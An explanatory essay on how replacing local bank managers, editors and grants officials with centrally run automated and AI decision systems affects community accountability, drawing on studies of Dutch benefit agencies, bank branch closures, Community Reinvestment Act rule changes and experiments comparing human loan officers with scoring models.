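# Loss of local accountability when centralized AI replaces community intermediaries

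## What local bank managers, editors and officials answered for

A community intermediary is a person or office that stands between residents and a larger institution and makes decisions about them locally. Examples include bank branch managers, town newspaper editors and caseworkers who rule on families' claims for public aid. For much of the twentieth century, such people held considerable power over everyday life in small places, and residents who disliked a decision often knew who had made it. Much of that work has since passed to centrally run AI, meaning software that makes or shapes decisions for many communities under rules set in one place. The term covers simple programs that check applications against fixed criteria, statistical models that score borrowers, and language models that write news stories.

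One worry about replacing local intermediaries with centralized AI is that residents may be unable to reach anyone who made a decision, can explain it or could change it. How much accountability a community loses depends on how much the old intermediaries answered for, and to whom.

### A manager, an editor and a grants official

A branch manager's judgment rested largely on soft information, which is knowledge about a person or place that is hard to record as data, such as a shopkeeper's reputation. Liberti and Petersen (2018), in *Information*, a survey of finance research, explain why such information kept decisions local. A record of bills paid on time means the same thing to a clerk in another city as to the person who compiled it, but the worth of an opinion that the borrower is honest depends on who formed it and how. So the loan officer who gathers soft information often decides whether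 to approve the loan. Lenders did find ways to turn such knowledge into numbers. In the nineteenth century, American credit agencies collected facts and rumors from local merchants, lawyers and bankers, and sold distant merchants two scores for each firm, one for its wealth and one for its ability and willingness to pay. A merchant could then give credit to strangers, but without whatever information the scores left out.

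Business owners described the manager's role to Federal Reserve staff, who held twelve listening sessions in 2018 and early 2019, nearly all in rural counties, in places that had lost bank branches. In the Federal Reserve's *Perspectives from Main Street* (2019), some of them recall a lender who had the authority to decide, understood the local market and would look for creative ways to make a loan possible. Residents reached such a lender by walking in. Where a town had a second bank, they could also take their business there. In Clark, South Dakota, a town of about 1,100 people, that meant a walk of a few hundred feet until one of the two banks closed in 2012, as Horowitz and Kokodoko (2018) relate in *How do bank closures affect rural communities?*

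Editors decided which events to report and how prominently. During the 2019 British general election, a false claim spread on social media that a story about a four-year-old boy sleeping on a hospital floor was fake. James Mitchinson, editor of the Yorkshire Post, responded with an open letter explaining to readers how journalists had verified the story. Firmstone, Steel and colleagues (2022) use this episode in *Trust and Ethics in Local Journalism* to introduce interviews with 31 journalists in six European countries. They conclude that local journalists face heightened accountability because their community can see them. The evidence is thin, because only seven of the 31 were local and they were describing their own conduct. In *Distinctions that Matter*, Reader (2006) found something similar when he interviewed top editors at 14 small and 14 large newspapers in the United States. When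 facing an ethical problem, editors at small papers worried more about the paper's relationship with its community, while those at large papers worried more about its professional reputation. Readers could stop an editor in the street or cancel a subscription. Elected councils had no say over what an independent paper printed, and courts intervened only for wrongs such as libel.

The caseworker example comes from the Dutch student grants office, which Bovens and Zouridis (2002) describe in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*. Before computers arrived in the mid-1960s, its officials had to establish whether applicants were gifted and poor. They had wide discretion, the authority to interpret a rule or depart from it in a particular case. Most of them knew their students, because the group stayed more or less the same from year to year. They sometimes telephoned a student to ask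 how things were going, or asked the dean about the student's progress. When the parents were small shopkeepers without proper accounts, the officials had to estimate the family's income.

A student could come to the office and argue, but there was no other grants office to go to. People who depend on welfare are in the same position. Lipsky (1980), in *Street-Level Bureaucracy*, the classic American study of frontline public workers, points out that poor people must accept whatever arrangements their community makes for welfare, health care and housing, and that a client who demands her rights too loudly risks antagonizing the worker who decides her case. That leaves elected bodies and courts. Voters can remove a council that runs its welfare office badly, and a judge can overturn a single decision.

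### What it takes to hold someone to account

A resident can know where an official sits and still have no hold over that official. Mark Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) defines accountability narrowly enough to test, as a relation in which an actor has to explain and justify his or her conduct to a forum, such as a superior, a journalist, a court or a parliament. The forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences, from a fine to the end of a public career. The consequences need only be possible, but without that possibility the actor is merely supplying information.

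Bovens also distinguishes accountability from transparency and participation, which people often confuse with it. An agency that publishes its rules is transparent, which helps a forum hold it to account but does not create a forum. Consulting residents before a decision is participation, whereas accountability comes afterward.

The three intermediaries were accountable to different degrees by this test. The branch manager answered to the bank, and a customer who disliked a decision could impose a consequence by leaving, provided there was another bank to go to. Mitchinson explained himself without any formal duty to do so. That can still count, since the definition includes obligations an actor takes on voluntarily, but readers had little beyond their subscriptions to enforce it. A superior signed off on the Dutch grants official's decisions, but Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens (2020) write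 in *Automated Discretion* that the Netherlands had no independent judge for administrative matters up to and including the 1980s, and that accountability to outsiders was largely absent. A student who knew exactly which official had refused him might still lack redress, meaning a way for an affected person or community to obtain an explanation, a reversal or compensation.

Local decision-makers had one clear advantage: a customer who was refused a loan at least knew which manager to ask about it. In large organizations, so many people contribute to a decision that an outsider cannot tell who should answer for it, which Bovens calls the problem of many hands. A court or parliament can get around this by holding the whole organization liable or blaming the person at the top, but then whoever made the mistake may never have to explain it.

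### Errors and value judgments

The head of the Dutch grants department sometimes saw a student arrive by car and refused him a grant, reasoning that anyone who could afford a car could pay for his own education. That decision may be wrong in two ways. If the student had borrowed the car, the refusal was an error, a decision that is wrong by the system's own stated rule, because the grants were for gifted young people without money. If he owned the car and needed it to get to lectures, whether it should count against his claim to public support is a value judgment, which more facts about the car would not settle.

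Errors and disputed value judgments also need different remedies. Evidence, such as a letter from the car's real owner, can correct an error, provided that somebody has to read it. A disputed value judgment needs a forum where people can argue about the standard and change it. Officials in the same system gave girls smaller grants than boys on the grounds that girls could sew their own clothes. An official or a computer could have applied that standard to every applicant without error. Software that makes fewer mistakes than a clerk may therefore give a community no more say than before over what counts as need, and possibly less.

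### From the counter to the system designer

Lipsky coined the term "street-level bureaucrats" for public workers, such as teachers, police officers and welfare workers, who deal directly with citizens and have substantial discretion over their cases. His main claim was that their separate decisions add up to the policy citizens experience, whatever the legislature intended. Bovens and Zouridis asked what happens to that claim when a computer handles the cases.

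The change in the grants office took about thirty years. At first the machines only stored information and printed the officers' decisions. But automating one step forced the office to standardize the step before it, which left officers less room for judgment. By the early 1980s they did little more than accept or reject what the computer proposed. In 1986 a new law specified the assessment in great detail, and form processors replaced the officers. They typed in the applications, the computer decided, and a person assessed a case only if the student lodged a formal objection. Bovens and Zouridis call this a screen-level bureaucracy, and they call the stage that followed a further reorganization around 1996 a system-level bureaucracy. In that stage, applicants increasingly entered their own data and the remaining staff turned to building and maintaining the system.

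Discretion passed to system designers, legal staff and IT specialists, who never met an applicant, because someone must decide what a statute's vague terms mean before a program can apply it. When they translated the rules on travel expenses into the student finance program, they chose an interpretation that the administrative court later rejected. A misreading in the program affects every student to whom the rule applies, whereas an official's misreading harms only the people in his own files. Bovens and Zouridis therefore regard the designers' choices as a form of lawmaking that parliament ought to check.

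Eighteen years later, Zouridis and colleagues found that discretion had moved further from staff at the counter. Agencies had linked their systems into chains. When Dutch parents register a birth, the municipality's record triggers a child benefit application. A computer decided 77 percent of these cases in 2014. The result then goes to another agency, which uses it to prepare an application for a means-tested supplement. An early mistake can therefore affect a decision by an office that did not make it. In some systems, staff cannot delete a wrong entry and can only attach a note to it. In the child benefit and income tax systems, even IT experts could not isolate the decision rules from the rest of the administrative process. Data analysts have also gained wide discretion, because they look for the patterns used to select citizens for closer inspection. Ministers and senior managers keep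 their formal authority to approve new IT applications, but Zouridis and colleagues judge political control of IT to be quite limited.

These findings concern conventional rule-based software in agencies that process very large numbers of routine cases. Neither work covers banks or newspapers, and language models differ from rule-based software in that their designers cannot point to a written rule for each output. Here, the findings are useful only for raising the question of who now makes the choices that the person at the counter used to make.

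### When the loss of discretion is a gain

Local discretion could be biased, corrupt or arbitrary, so losing it is not always harmful. Someone who can make an exception for a deserving applicant can also make one for a relative, or for money. Lipsky, who attributed the problem to the structure of the work, wrote that frontline workers at best find fair ways to process large numbers of people, and at worst give in to favoritism and stereotyping. Economists have also measured bias among loan officers.

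Not every local lender used the freedom that others remember fondly. At the Federal Reserve sessions, some business owners said the bank they had lost had decided everything by company policy, without regard to individual or local needs. Several participants had heard from bank employees that the bank did not lend in their community at all. The closeness that made newspaper editors answerable also created a weakness in their papers. Firmstone and colleagues review research suggesting that local papers may avoid departing from the views of a community's dominant groups. In the Shelter Island Reporter's *Inside Out* column, a small-town editor wrote that the worst trait of such papers was quashing stories that "might make it dicey to walk to the post office the next day."

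One merit of software, however, is that it cannot look out of the window to see who came by car. Research that Bovens and Zouridis cite on comparable agencies also found that the legal quality of decisions rose strongly when expert systems fully supported them. Most errors occurred where the support was incomplete and officials relied on it too heavily, which suggests a risk in leaving a person only nominally in charge.

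Before 1990 a Dutch prosecutor could reduce a speeding fine if the driver convincingly showed that a traffic sign had been missing. The automated system that replaced this procedure is more rigid, because the fine is fixed and the law allows no such reduction. This hurts drivers with a good excuse but helps those who would have made a bad impression on the police officer. Deciding which group matters more is a value judgment.

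### Five questions to ask of each case

Whether a community has lost accountability in a particular case turns on facts, and five questions bring most of them out.

1. Who decided? In the grants office it was an official, and later a program whose terms the designers had chosen.
2. Whom could a resident ask? A help desk that can describe a decision but knows nothing of the reasons for it is a poor substitute for the person who made it.
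3. Who could reverse the decision? This may be someone quite different from the person who explains it, such as a supervisor or a judge.
4. Who could change the rule? Reversing one refusal leaves the next applicant facing the same standard. Usually only the system's owner can change it, but some designs include a locally adjustable policy, which is a rule, threshold or instruction that a community can change within an AI system it does not own.
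5. Who bore the cost of a mistake? The system-level agencies that Zouridis and colleagues studied expect citizens to notice and report errors in their data, so part of the cost falls on them even when the agency eventually puts things right.

The answers establish who was accountable, but not whether residents fared worse afterwards, because a town that loses its bank may already have been in decline. To find out, researchers look for a natural experiment, an event that changed some places but not otherwise similar ones. Comparing the two groups shows the event's effect, as long as nothing else set them apart.

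## Bank branches that closed

Bank mergers have given economists a natural experiment of this kind. When two large banks merge, the new bank often has two branches close together and shuts one. The neighborhoods at risk are therefore those where the two networks happened to overlap, regardless of how well the local shops are doing.

### Small-business loans after a merger

Nguyen (2019), in *Are Credit Markets Still Local?*, applied this idea to American branch closures in the 2000s. She compared census tracts, which are neighborhood-sized areas defined by the US Census Bureau, within the same county. A tract was exposed to a merger if both merging banks had a branch there. She used only mergers in which each bank held at least $10 billion in assets, since banks of that size do not merge because of business in one neighborhood. The merged bank's choice of which branch to shut could still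 reflect local business, so she estimated the effect of closures from exposure alone. Economists call exposure an instrument here because it makes a closure more likely and has no other way of affecting the outcome.

After a branch closed, new small-business lending in its tract fell by $453,000 a year, a little under a tenth of the $4.7 million base, and stayed low for up to six years. Chicago Policy Review's *In Small-Business Lending, Technology Hasn’t Replaced Face-to-Face Contact* puts the total at $2.7 million in loans that the branch might otherwise have made. The decline was steeper in marginalized neighborhoods and during the financial crisis, and it disappeared six miles from the closed branch.

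The estimated gap remained under different choices of comparison area. It averaged about 2.5 loans a year across all exposed tracts, including those where no branch closed, and about 1.9 when Nguyen compared exposed tracts only with others less than 15 miles away.

The drop in lending was confined to a six-mile radius around the closed branch, which suggests that the bank lost something it held only there. Soft information, such as a loan officer's knowledge of which customers were reliable, fits that description. The officer had left or moved, and a successor needed years to learn the same things. If lenders had relied on tax returns and bank statements, a shopkeeper could have sent the same papers to a bank ten miles away and received much the same answer. If the merged bank had simply become stricter, lending should have fallen wherever it did business, but it did not fall significantly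 in tracts where only the acquired bank had a branch.

Mortgages are a useful comparison because lenders decide on them largely from credit histories and proof of income. Mortgage lending barely changed after the closures, though in poorer tracts it dipped, then recovered when another branch opened. Lenders there approved the same share of applications throughout, so the dip came from fewer applications. Small-business lending did not recover as quickly.

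Nguyen also tested other explanations. More expensive loans due to weaker competition did not account for the decline, and neither did owners turning to credit cards or borrowing against their homes. Still, the evidence for soft information is indirect. It comes from the pattern of lost loans, and nobody recorded what the departing loan officers knew or how they used it.

### Jobs in the United States, interest rates in Portugal

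Fewer loans may not mean fewer jobs if firms can find money elsewhere or did not need it badly. In *Out of Sight, Out of Mind*, a Federal Reserve staff paper, Ranish, Stella and Zhang (2024) examined whether branch closures affected employment. They followed American firms with a single location and no more than 20 employees from 1990 to 2020, excluding finance, insurance, real estate and government. For each firm, they calculated the share of bank branches within five kilometers that had closed. They also relied on mergers, using those among the largest one percent of banks by number of branches.

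A simple comparison showed no connection between branch closures and job growth, but closures that followed from mergers between banks with overlapping branches did slow growth, and the effect built up over time. When a quarter of nearby branches shut, which is typical of places that have closures, small firms' employment growth over the next five years was about four percentage points lower. The rate at which new firms opened was also about 1.3 percentage points lower the following year, compared with an average of roughly nine percent. Existing firms were no more likely to close.

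The firms in this sample had, on average, about 36 branches within five kilometers. The study included only places where two large banks had branches near each other. This excluded about a fifth of small firms, which were in areas averaging four or five branches. Clark, South Dakota, which went from two banks to one, would not qualify. Nguyen's study has the same gap, because it counted a tract as exposed only if two large banks had branches there. Ranish and colleagues expect the damage to be greater where a closure leaves no bank, because small banks lend more to small firms and distance matters more to their borrowers. That is plausible, but their data cannot confirm it.

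In Portugal, researchers could separate the loss of a familiar lender from the loss of a competitor. Portuguese banks had to close branches in 2012, but in 2018 Portugal still had one of the highest branch densities in the world, so affected firms could usually find another bank nearby. Bonfim, Nogueira and Ongena (2021), in *“Sorry, We’re Closed”*, matched loans to firms whose branch had closed with similar loans from similar banks. Firms that switched banks in normal times got an interest rate 0.63 percentage points lower on average, which saves €630 a year on a €100,000 loan, but firms that switched because their branch had closed got no discount.

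Firms that switched banks after a branch closure did not get the discount that other switchers got, as theories of information hold-up predict. A bank that knows a firm well can charge it slightly more than its risk justifies, because rival banks cannot tell whether a newcomer is a sound borrower or one that its own bank has turned down. A firm that switches by choice does so when a rival offers better terms, but a firm whose branch has closed has lost the lender that knew it and has to accept what a new bank offers. The firms without the discount defaulted less often than ordinary switchers, so the new banks were not charging them for extra risk. Bonfim and colleagues found the same pattern in areas where the closures had hardly affected competition.

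In both the American and Portuguese findings, a lender's knowledge of a firm has value, and another bank nearby does not immediately replace it. The damage lasted longer in the United States, where lending stayed down for years, than in Portugal, where the penalty applied only to the first loan from a new bank. Part of the difference may come from what the researchers measured. A comparison of interest rates covers only firms that obtained a loan, whereas Nguyen's totals also fall when a firm is refused or never applies.

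The two studies also differ on distance. Ranish and colleagues found a larger effect on job growth when they widened the radius to ten kilometers, slightly beyond the point where Nguyen's lending losses had faded. The findings conflict less than they seem to, because losing a quarter of the branches within ten kilometers is usually a much bigger loss than losing a quarter of those within five. The effect on new firms, though, disappeared at the wider radius.

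The employment finding is also less secure than the lending finding. Ranish and colleagues acknowledge that Greenstone, Mas and Nguyen (2020) found that cuts in bank lending had almost no effect on small firms' employment. They reply that a branch closure is easier to measure than a cut in a bank's willingness to lend. Evidence from Sweden gives them some support. Amberg and Becker (2024) report in *Banking Without Branches* that two thirds of Swedish branches closed in two decades, and Ranish and colleagues cite their results as linking the shrinking network to lower employment and sales. Unlike the American firms, the Swedish firms also went out of business more often.

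### What the loan figures leave out

These researchers measured credit or its effects, not accountability. They did not ask whether borrowers could question a refusal before the branch closed, or whom they could ask afterwards. Their figures would not distinguish a manager who gave reasons from one who gave none if both made the same loans. Liberti and Petersen's account of soft information implies that borrowers who lost an officer who knew them probably also lost someone with the power to decide, but none of these studies tested that.

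Bank executives, not AI, decided on these closures, mostly after mergers. Much of the evidence comes from the 1990s and 2000s. The findings apply to centrally run AI by analogy, since they show what can happen to borrowers when the person with local knowledge leaves, whatever replaces them.

Online lenders are one possible replacement for closed branches. In *Relationships Matter* (2021), the National Community Reinvestment Coalition, an advocacy group for lending in poorer areas, found that lenders with no branch in the county and business credit-card companies increased their combined share of small-business lending from 25 percent in 2012 to 37 percent in 2018. Lending by banks with a local branch held steady, so the other lenders seem to have added credit without displacing those banks. The data leave out most smaller banks and all loans above $1 million.

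Ranish and colleagues are less convinced that distance no longer matters. They cite 2023 research showing that the average distance between lender and borrower has grown, but that banks themselves have not lent much farther away. They conclude that small firms still depend on local banks, except for a small set of specialized loans. They also acknowledge that most of the merger closures behind their estimates happened in the early and middle part of the study period, which limits what they can say about recent years. Neither source tracks where firms borrowed after losing a branch, so it is unclear whether online credit reaches the same firms or mainly those whose accounts were already good enough for a lender that didn't know them.

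### Where an American bank must answer for its lending

Closing a branch can also reduce a bank's legal duties. Congress passed the Community Reinvestment Act in 1977 in response to redlining, the practice of refusing credit to whole neighborhoods, mostly minority ones. The act requires federal regulators to assess how well a bank meets the credit needs of "its entire community," including low- and moderate-income neighborhoods. Examiners publish one of four ratings for each bank, from outstanding to substantial noncompliance. A weak rating can count against a bank that wants to open branches or merge, as the law firm Venable (2026) explains.

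The American examinations of banks are a form of accountability by Bovens's definition, with the regulator as the forum. Residents benefit only indirectly, since a poor rating does not overturn anyone's refusal. The examinations also offer a different kind of protection from the review that British residents can request when local cash services close, because examiners look at a bank's record across an area.

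Under rules that regulators adopted in 1995, examiners judge a bank mainly within its assessment areas, which the trade publication Banking Dive describes as the territory served by its branches, ATMs and offices. A large bank's assessment area can include only part of a county, so when the bank closes its last facility in a town, it may drop that town from the area while continuing to lend there online or by phone. The bank then no longer has to show that it meets the town's needs.

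Forbright Bank in Chevy Chase, Maryland, gathered more than $4 billion in online deposits in two years and now plans to sell its branches and go fully digital, according to *D.C. area bank cuts ties with its branches for a digital future* (Reosti, 2026). Towns with Forbright branches may keep them under a new owner, but the act as currently applied offers little to the bank's depositors elsewhere.

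In 2023 the three federal bank regulators (the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation) tried to close this gap. Their new rule would have had examiners assess certain banks wherever they did enough retail lending, with or without a branch. Banking and business groups sued. In 2024 a federal judge in Texas blocked the rule, reasoning that a bank's "entire community" probably does not extend beyond the places where it has deposit-taking facilities.

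The rule has never taken effect, and two of the three agencies that wrote it no longer defend it. In July 2025 all three proposed to rescind it and return to the 1995 framework. On July 1, 2026 the OCC and FDIC moved to drop their part of the appeal, while the Federal Reserve reported that it was close to completing its own rulemaking (Orrick, *OCC and FDIC move to exit CRA appeal*, 2026). The OCC and FDIC's *Motion for Entry of Judgment* (2026), filed on July 31, asks the Texas court to strike down the rule for the banks they supervise and to declare that the act does not let them assess a bank's retail lending outside the areas where it has physical facilities and accepts deposits. The groups that had sued did not oppose the request, and the agencies waived any right to appeal. If the judge grants the motion, a future head of either agency will find it hard to bring online lending back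 under area-based review without new legislation.

On the same day, the two agencies proposed revising the 1995 rules, which have remained in force throughout. The proposal would raise the threshold for a large bank from about $1.6 billion in assets to more than $10 billion, according to Covington's *The 2026 OCC/FDIC Community Reinvestment Act Proposal* (2026). That would move 376 banks out of the top category, the only one in which examiners apply the Service Test, which covers where a bank's branches are and how well its other ways of serving customers work. Only 86 banks, roughly 3 percent, would face the act's full requirements, according to Sweet's Associated Press report, *Regulators propose overhaul to law governing how banks lend* (2026). Comments were due by October 13, and in September Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee asked for more time to study the proposal,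 which is more than 400 pages long (Sanneh, *House Dems seek extended comment period on Trump CRA rewrite*, 2026).

Raising the thresholds would spare smaller banks, which are the most likely to lend on local knowledge, much of the work of collecting and reporting data. The proposal would also give more weight to a bank's loans in a community than to the number of its branches, and loans are what a business owner needs. But it would leave the underlying geography almost unchanged, so a bank that lends everywhere from a few offices would still answer mainly for the places around those offices.

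Nguyen's research includes one sign that regulators' attention can help protect small-business lending after a merger. She analyzed eight mergers from 2008 and 2009 separately from her main sample because federal authorities had been heavily involved in them. Exposed tracts lost branches after these mergers too, but small-business lending did not fall. She suggests that close oversight may have restrained the merged banks. Eight mergers in two abnormal years are thin evidence, and the federal money that went into five of them may have mattered as much as the scrutiny.

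### New branches since late 2025

The long decline in the number of American bank branches has recently reversed. *In reversal, banks now open more branches than they close* (Place, August 2026) reported that the national total had risen for three quarters in a row, the first sustained increase in 17 years.

Banks that have explained their branch plans talk mainly about deposits. Citizens, a regional bank, is closing most of its supermarket branches and replacing about half of them with standalone branches nearby. Its executives said the move could bring in $20 billion to $30 billion in low-cost deposits (Kline, 2026, *Citizens to exit in-store branches, build standalones nearby*). In Maine, Northeast Bank is adding a branch in Bangor and renovating its seven existing ones, also to attract deposits (Reosti, 2026, *Maine bank hopes branch makeovers will attract deposits*).

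A rising number of branches shows that banks still want customers to be able to walk in, but particular towns can keep losing branches while the total rises. New branches may not restore the lending relationships that closures ended. Ranish and colleagues counted every closure, even where another bank opened nearby, reasoning that a firm whose lender has left must build a relationship with a new one. A bank can also open a staffed branch and still send every loan application to a central office or a scoring program, so the total does not show who decides on loans.

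## Loan decisions made by software instead of a loan officer

How much a borrower loses when a scoring program replaces a loan officer depends on what the officer would have done with the application. Economists have compared human and automated decisions on several kinds of credit and found mixed results.

### One application, judged two ways

*The Impact of Incentives and Communication Costs on Information Production and Use* (Qian, Strahan and Yang, 2015) describes a Chinese copper company, "Company A", that applied to a large state-owned bank in 2005 for a loan to pay for its restructuring. Its sales and profits had been falling since 2000, and it had repaid several bank loans late. On that record it would have received a very low rating and probably been refused. But the loan officers talked at length with its managers and learned that a second company was negotiating to help with the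 restructuring, which neither company would confirm publicly. The officers raised the rating, and Company A got the loan and repaid it on time.

Loan officers had discretion over the rating, a number from one to eight, which they could change based on information that no outsider could check. A committee of senior branch officials, including at least one who had taken no part in the earlier steps, made the final decision by vote.

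Suppose Company A had instead asked for credit from a lender that relied on a score. *Machine + Man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2019) describes such a system, which a company called Credit2B runs for suppliers that let business customers pay later. Every month the suppliers upload what each customer owes and how late it is, and Credit2B adds financial statements, public filings and other data. A neural network, a program that learns patterns from past cases, then estimates how likely the customer is to pay on time and produces a score from 0 to 100. The system recommends a credit line by taking a maximum sum suited to the volume of trade and reducing it according to the score. Company A's late payments would have lowered its score, and its private negotiations would not have affected it because they appeared in no ledger or filing.

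As in the Dutch grants office, the people who design the automated system hold most of the discretion. Someone at the scoring company chose to predict late payment and decided which records to use and how steeply credit should fall with the score. The lender's managers then decide how closely their staff must follow the recommendation. Some of Credit2B's clients allowed no departures, while others allowed small ones or required a senior manager's approval. The formula is proprietary, so a customer who loses credit cannot examine it.

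### Chinese officers who had to sign their ratings

Before 2002, a group of officers at Company A's bank produced each rating and branch executives signed the report, so nobody was personally responsible for the rating. China joined the World Trade Organization in December 2001, and its state-owned banks reorganized their lending to prepare for foreign competition. Individual officers now had to sign their own ratings, and the bank could hold them liable for bad loans based on inaccurate ratings. The order came from the top and was not a response to trouble at particular branches, which makes the change useful as a natural experiment.

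Qian and colleagues compared 3,665 loans from before the reform with 33,996 loans made between 2004 and 2006. A rating of eight was supposed to mean the safest borrower.

| Officers' rating | Repaid in full and on time, before reform | Repaid in full and on time, after reform |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 57.7% | 72.8% |
| 4 | 52.8% | 80.3% |
| 5 | 49.3% | 86.1% |
| 6 | 46.7% | 92.2% |
| 7 | 56.1% | 95.2% |
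| 8 | 61.7% | 100% |

Before the reform, the ratings barely predicted who would repay. Firms that had defaulted in the previous year even tended to get slightly better ratings than others. Afterwards, higher ratings reliably went with better repayment, and the bank gave them real weight in setting interest rates. Officers also began to use the two lowest ratings, which they had almost never given before. Career incentives probably helped, since an officer whose past loans had performed one standard deviation better was about 23 percentage points more likely to be promoted.

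Not all of the improvement can be attributed to the reform. Repayment rose at every rating, during an economic boom and among borrowers whose finances were healthier to begin with. The study also had no similar bank without the reform for comparison. The stronger evidence is that the ratings became better at distinguishing good borrowers from bad ones, and this held when Qian and colleagues accounted for competition from nearby banks.

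*The Impact of Organizational and Incentive Structures on Soft Information* (2010), an earlier draft of the paper, found that the bank gave the officer's rating less weight when a higher branch approved the loan. It suggests that officers put less effort into ratings read by someone they don't work with every day. However, the bank mostly sent loans to a higher branch when the borrower, the branch or the region already looked risky, so the distance between officer and approver may not be the whole explanation.

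Like other branch staff, these officers answered to their bank, and local connections could lead to bad lending decisions. Company C, a struggling textile firm partly owned by local government, could not have convinced the loan officers on its merits, so its executives lobbied government officials, who pressed the bank. The officers rated the firm favorably, the bank made the loan, and Company C defaulted.

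### Suppliers who could adjust the score

Costello and colleagues tested what happens when people can correct a model. In November 2018 they randomly split 428 of Credit2B's lenders into two groups. One group got a slider set to the recommended credit line and was told to move it if they had private information about the customer. The other group saw only the recommendation. Neither group knew about the experiment, which covered nearly 500,000 borrowers.

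Lenders with the slider increased their departures from the model by 18 percent relative to the control group. They made many small cuts and a few large increases, moving credit toward customers the model had scored poorly, but did not lend more in total. Over the following two months, late payment fell 13 percent more in their portfolios than in the control group's.

Almost all of that gain came from private firms that had no social media accounts. For listed companies, and for private firms with a Facebook, Twitter or LinkedIn account, lenders with sliders did no better than those without. Human knowledge therefore helped where the model had the least information, which is a narrower role than relationship lenders once had. A typical lender in the sample had more than 7,000 customers and could hardly have known most of them.

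When several suppliers competed for the same customer, the slider worsened payment performance. But orders rose, and Costello and colleagues suspect that some lenders used the slider to win sales. The trial was short, and Costello sits on Credit2B's advisory board. Suppliers trade with their customers constantly, so a bank officer who sees a borrower once a year might have less to add than a supplier does.

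### Car loans judged by people and by a machine

In 2013, a large American car lender began using an automated system that made the whole underwriting decision. It kept its human underwriters and randomly assigned each application to them or to the system. About two million applications from some 4,000 dealerships were assigned this way, and 140,000 became loans. Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2021), in *Rise of the Machines*, found that the system's loans were 10.2 percent more profitable than the human underwriters' loans. Its borrowers were 1.6 percentage points less likely to default, and they paid interest rates 0.44 points higher, or about $88 a year on a balance of $20,000.

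The lender gained from both differences, while borrowers gained only from the first. Comparing completed loans also cannot show whether applicants rejected by either side would have repaid.

Some of the human underwriters' mistakes involved a limit in the lender's own rules. A loan to a high-risk borrower for more than 125 percent of the car's value needed an exception and a higher interest rate. Lenders competed for loans, so underwriters had a reason to approve risky borrowers for loans just below that limit. Human-approved loans were more common in that range and went to weaker borrowers. After three years, the default rate there was eight percentage points lower for the machine's loans.

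Costello and colleagues found that people helped most with obscure borrowers. In *Rise of the Machines*, published in 2025, a car lender's underwriters matched the machine on simple, low-risk loans but did worse on complex ones. The suppliers in the first study hear from a customer with every order, whereas the car lender's staff worked on applications sent by dealers, so they had discretion but little soft information to use. Automation takes little from a community when a remote office already made the decision from a file, but it may take more when it replaces someone who knows the applicant.

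### Pandemic loans to Black-owned firms

A loan officer who knows the applicant may also be prejudiced. The Paycheck Protection Program, through which the US government supported small businesses in 2020 and 2021, gave economists a rare chance to look for such prejudice. Private lenders made the loans, but the government guaranteed each one in full and set its size as a fixed share of payroll, so lenders had no credit risk to weigh. They received far more applications than they could process, however, and could decide whom to serve.

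Howell, Kuchler and colleagues (2024), in *Lender Automation and Racial Disparities in Credit Access*, estimated owners' race from their names and locations. Small banks, which look best in accounts of relationship lending, made 3.3 percent of their loans to Black-owned firms. The share was 6.2 percent at the four largest banks and 26.5 percent at fintech lenders, the online firms with the most automated systems.

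Much of that gap has causes other than discrimination. Automated lenders can afford to make smaller loans and they reach places with few branches, both of which favor Black-owned firms. Black-owned firms were 40 percentage points more likely than other firms to have borrowed from a fintech lender, but the difference fell to 12 points when Howell and colleagues compared firms of similar size, location and industry.

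Two further tests make discrimination hard to rule out. Lendio, an online loan marketplace, sent about 280,000 completed applications to banks and fintech lenders more or less at random, without letting applicants choose the lender. Fintech lenders approved Black-owned and other firms at the same rate. At conventional lenders, Black-owned firms were 3.9 percentage points less likely to get the loan, and they were more likely to end up with no loan from anyone. The second test used small banks that hired a software company to process their applications partway through the program. The share of their loans going to Black-owned firms rose by six percentage points from 4.4 percent, compared with similar banks that did not automate. The effect was larger in areas with more racial hostility, as measured by internet searches, tests of bias, and other indicators.

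The software checked payroll and other documents but did not predict who would repay, so the findings do not show that a scoring model would treat Black applicants fairly. One of the researchers also works for Ocrolus, a firm that digitizes financial documents for lenders and supplied some of the data. Still, because applications were routed at random, the findings are strong evidence that human processing kept some owners from getting a loan.

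Besides racial prejudice, a loan officer's economic outlook can affect a loan. D'Acunto, Gao and colleagues found in *Subjective Expectations and Financial Intermediation* that officers' own forecasts of inflation and growth changed whether they would lend to the same borrower, and at what price.

The Chinese and American results are compatible. Officers who signed their ratings took more care because the bank could trace a default to them. But when an officer refuses a good applicant, there is no default to trace. Personal liability for bad loans may therefore improve what a bank knows without helping the people it wrongly turns away, unless someone also reviews the refusals.

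### Officers brought back to work with AI

A Chinese lender in Zhejiang province makes loans of a few hundred thousand yuan each to small businesses. Loan officers made the decisions from 2016 to 2020, and an AI model made them alone from 2021 to mid-2023, according to *The value of Man in AI and Man* (2026), a set of slides. Since then, officers have seen the model's recommendation when making decisions.

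Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, studied that last arrangement. Officers added more profit beyond the model's advice when they used more soft information, such as a family's willingness to help or the story behind a lawsuit, and less when their interests diverged from the company's. Both results match the earlier research, including the findings on Chinese officers who gave in to pressure and American underwriters who crowded below a cut-off.

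A loan officer who has the authority to disagree with the software but never does would add little. Tian Lu of Arizona State University ran a field experiment in which loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when he encouraged them to question AI recommendations instead of accepting them automatically, according to ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026).

All of these studies evaluate decisions mainly by profit, repayment or fairness between groups, rather than by whether a refused applicant can find out why.

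### What a refused applicant learns

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a US law from the 1970s, bars lending discrimination on grounds such as race and sex and requires lenders to send an adverse action notice when they refuse credit. Under Regulation B, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's (CFPB) detailed rules for the act, lenders generally have 30 days after receiving a completed application to send the notice. They must either state the specific principal reasons for the refusal or tell applicants that they can ask for them. Saying that an applicant failed to meet internal standards or reach a qualifying score is not enough.

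The same duty applies whether the lender relies on an officer's judgment or a score. The lender must name the factors it actually used, even if an applicant would find them puzzling, and the official commentary gives the age of the applicant's car as an example. But the lender doesn't have to explain how a factor counted. It can write "length of residence" without adding that the applicant's was too short. The commentary also suggests that listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help.

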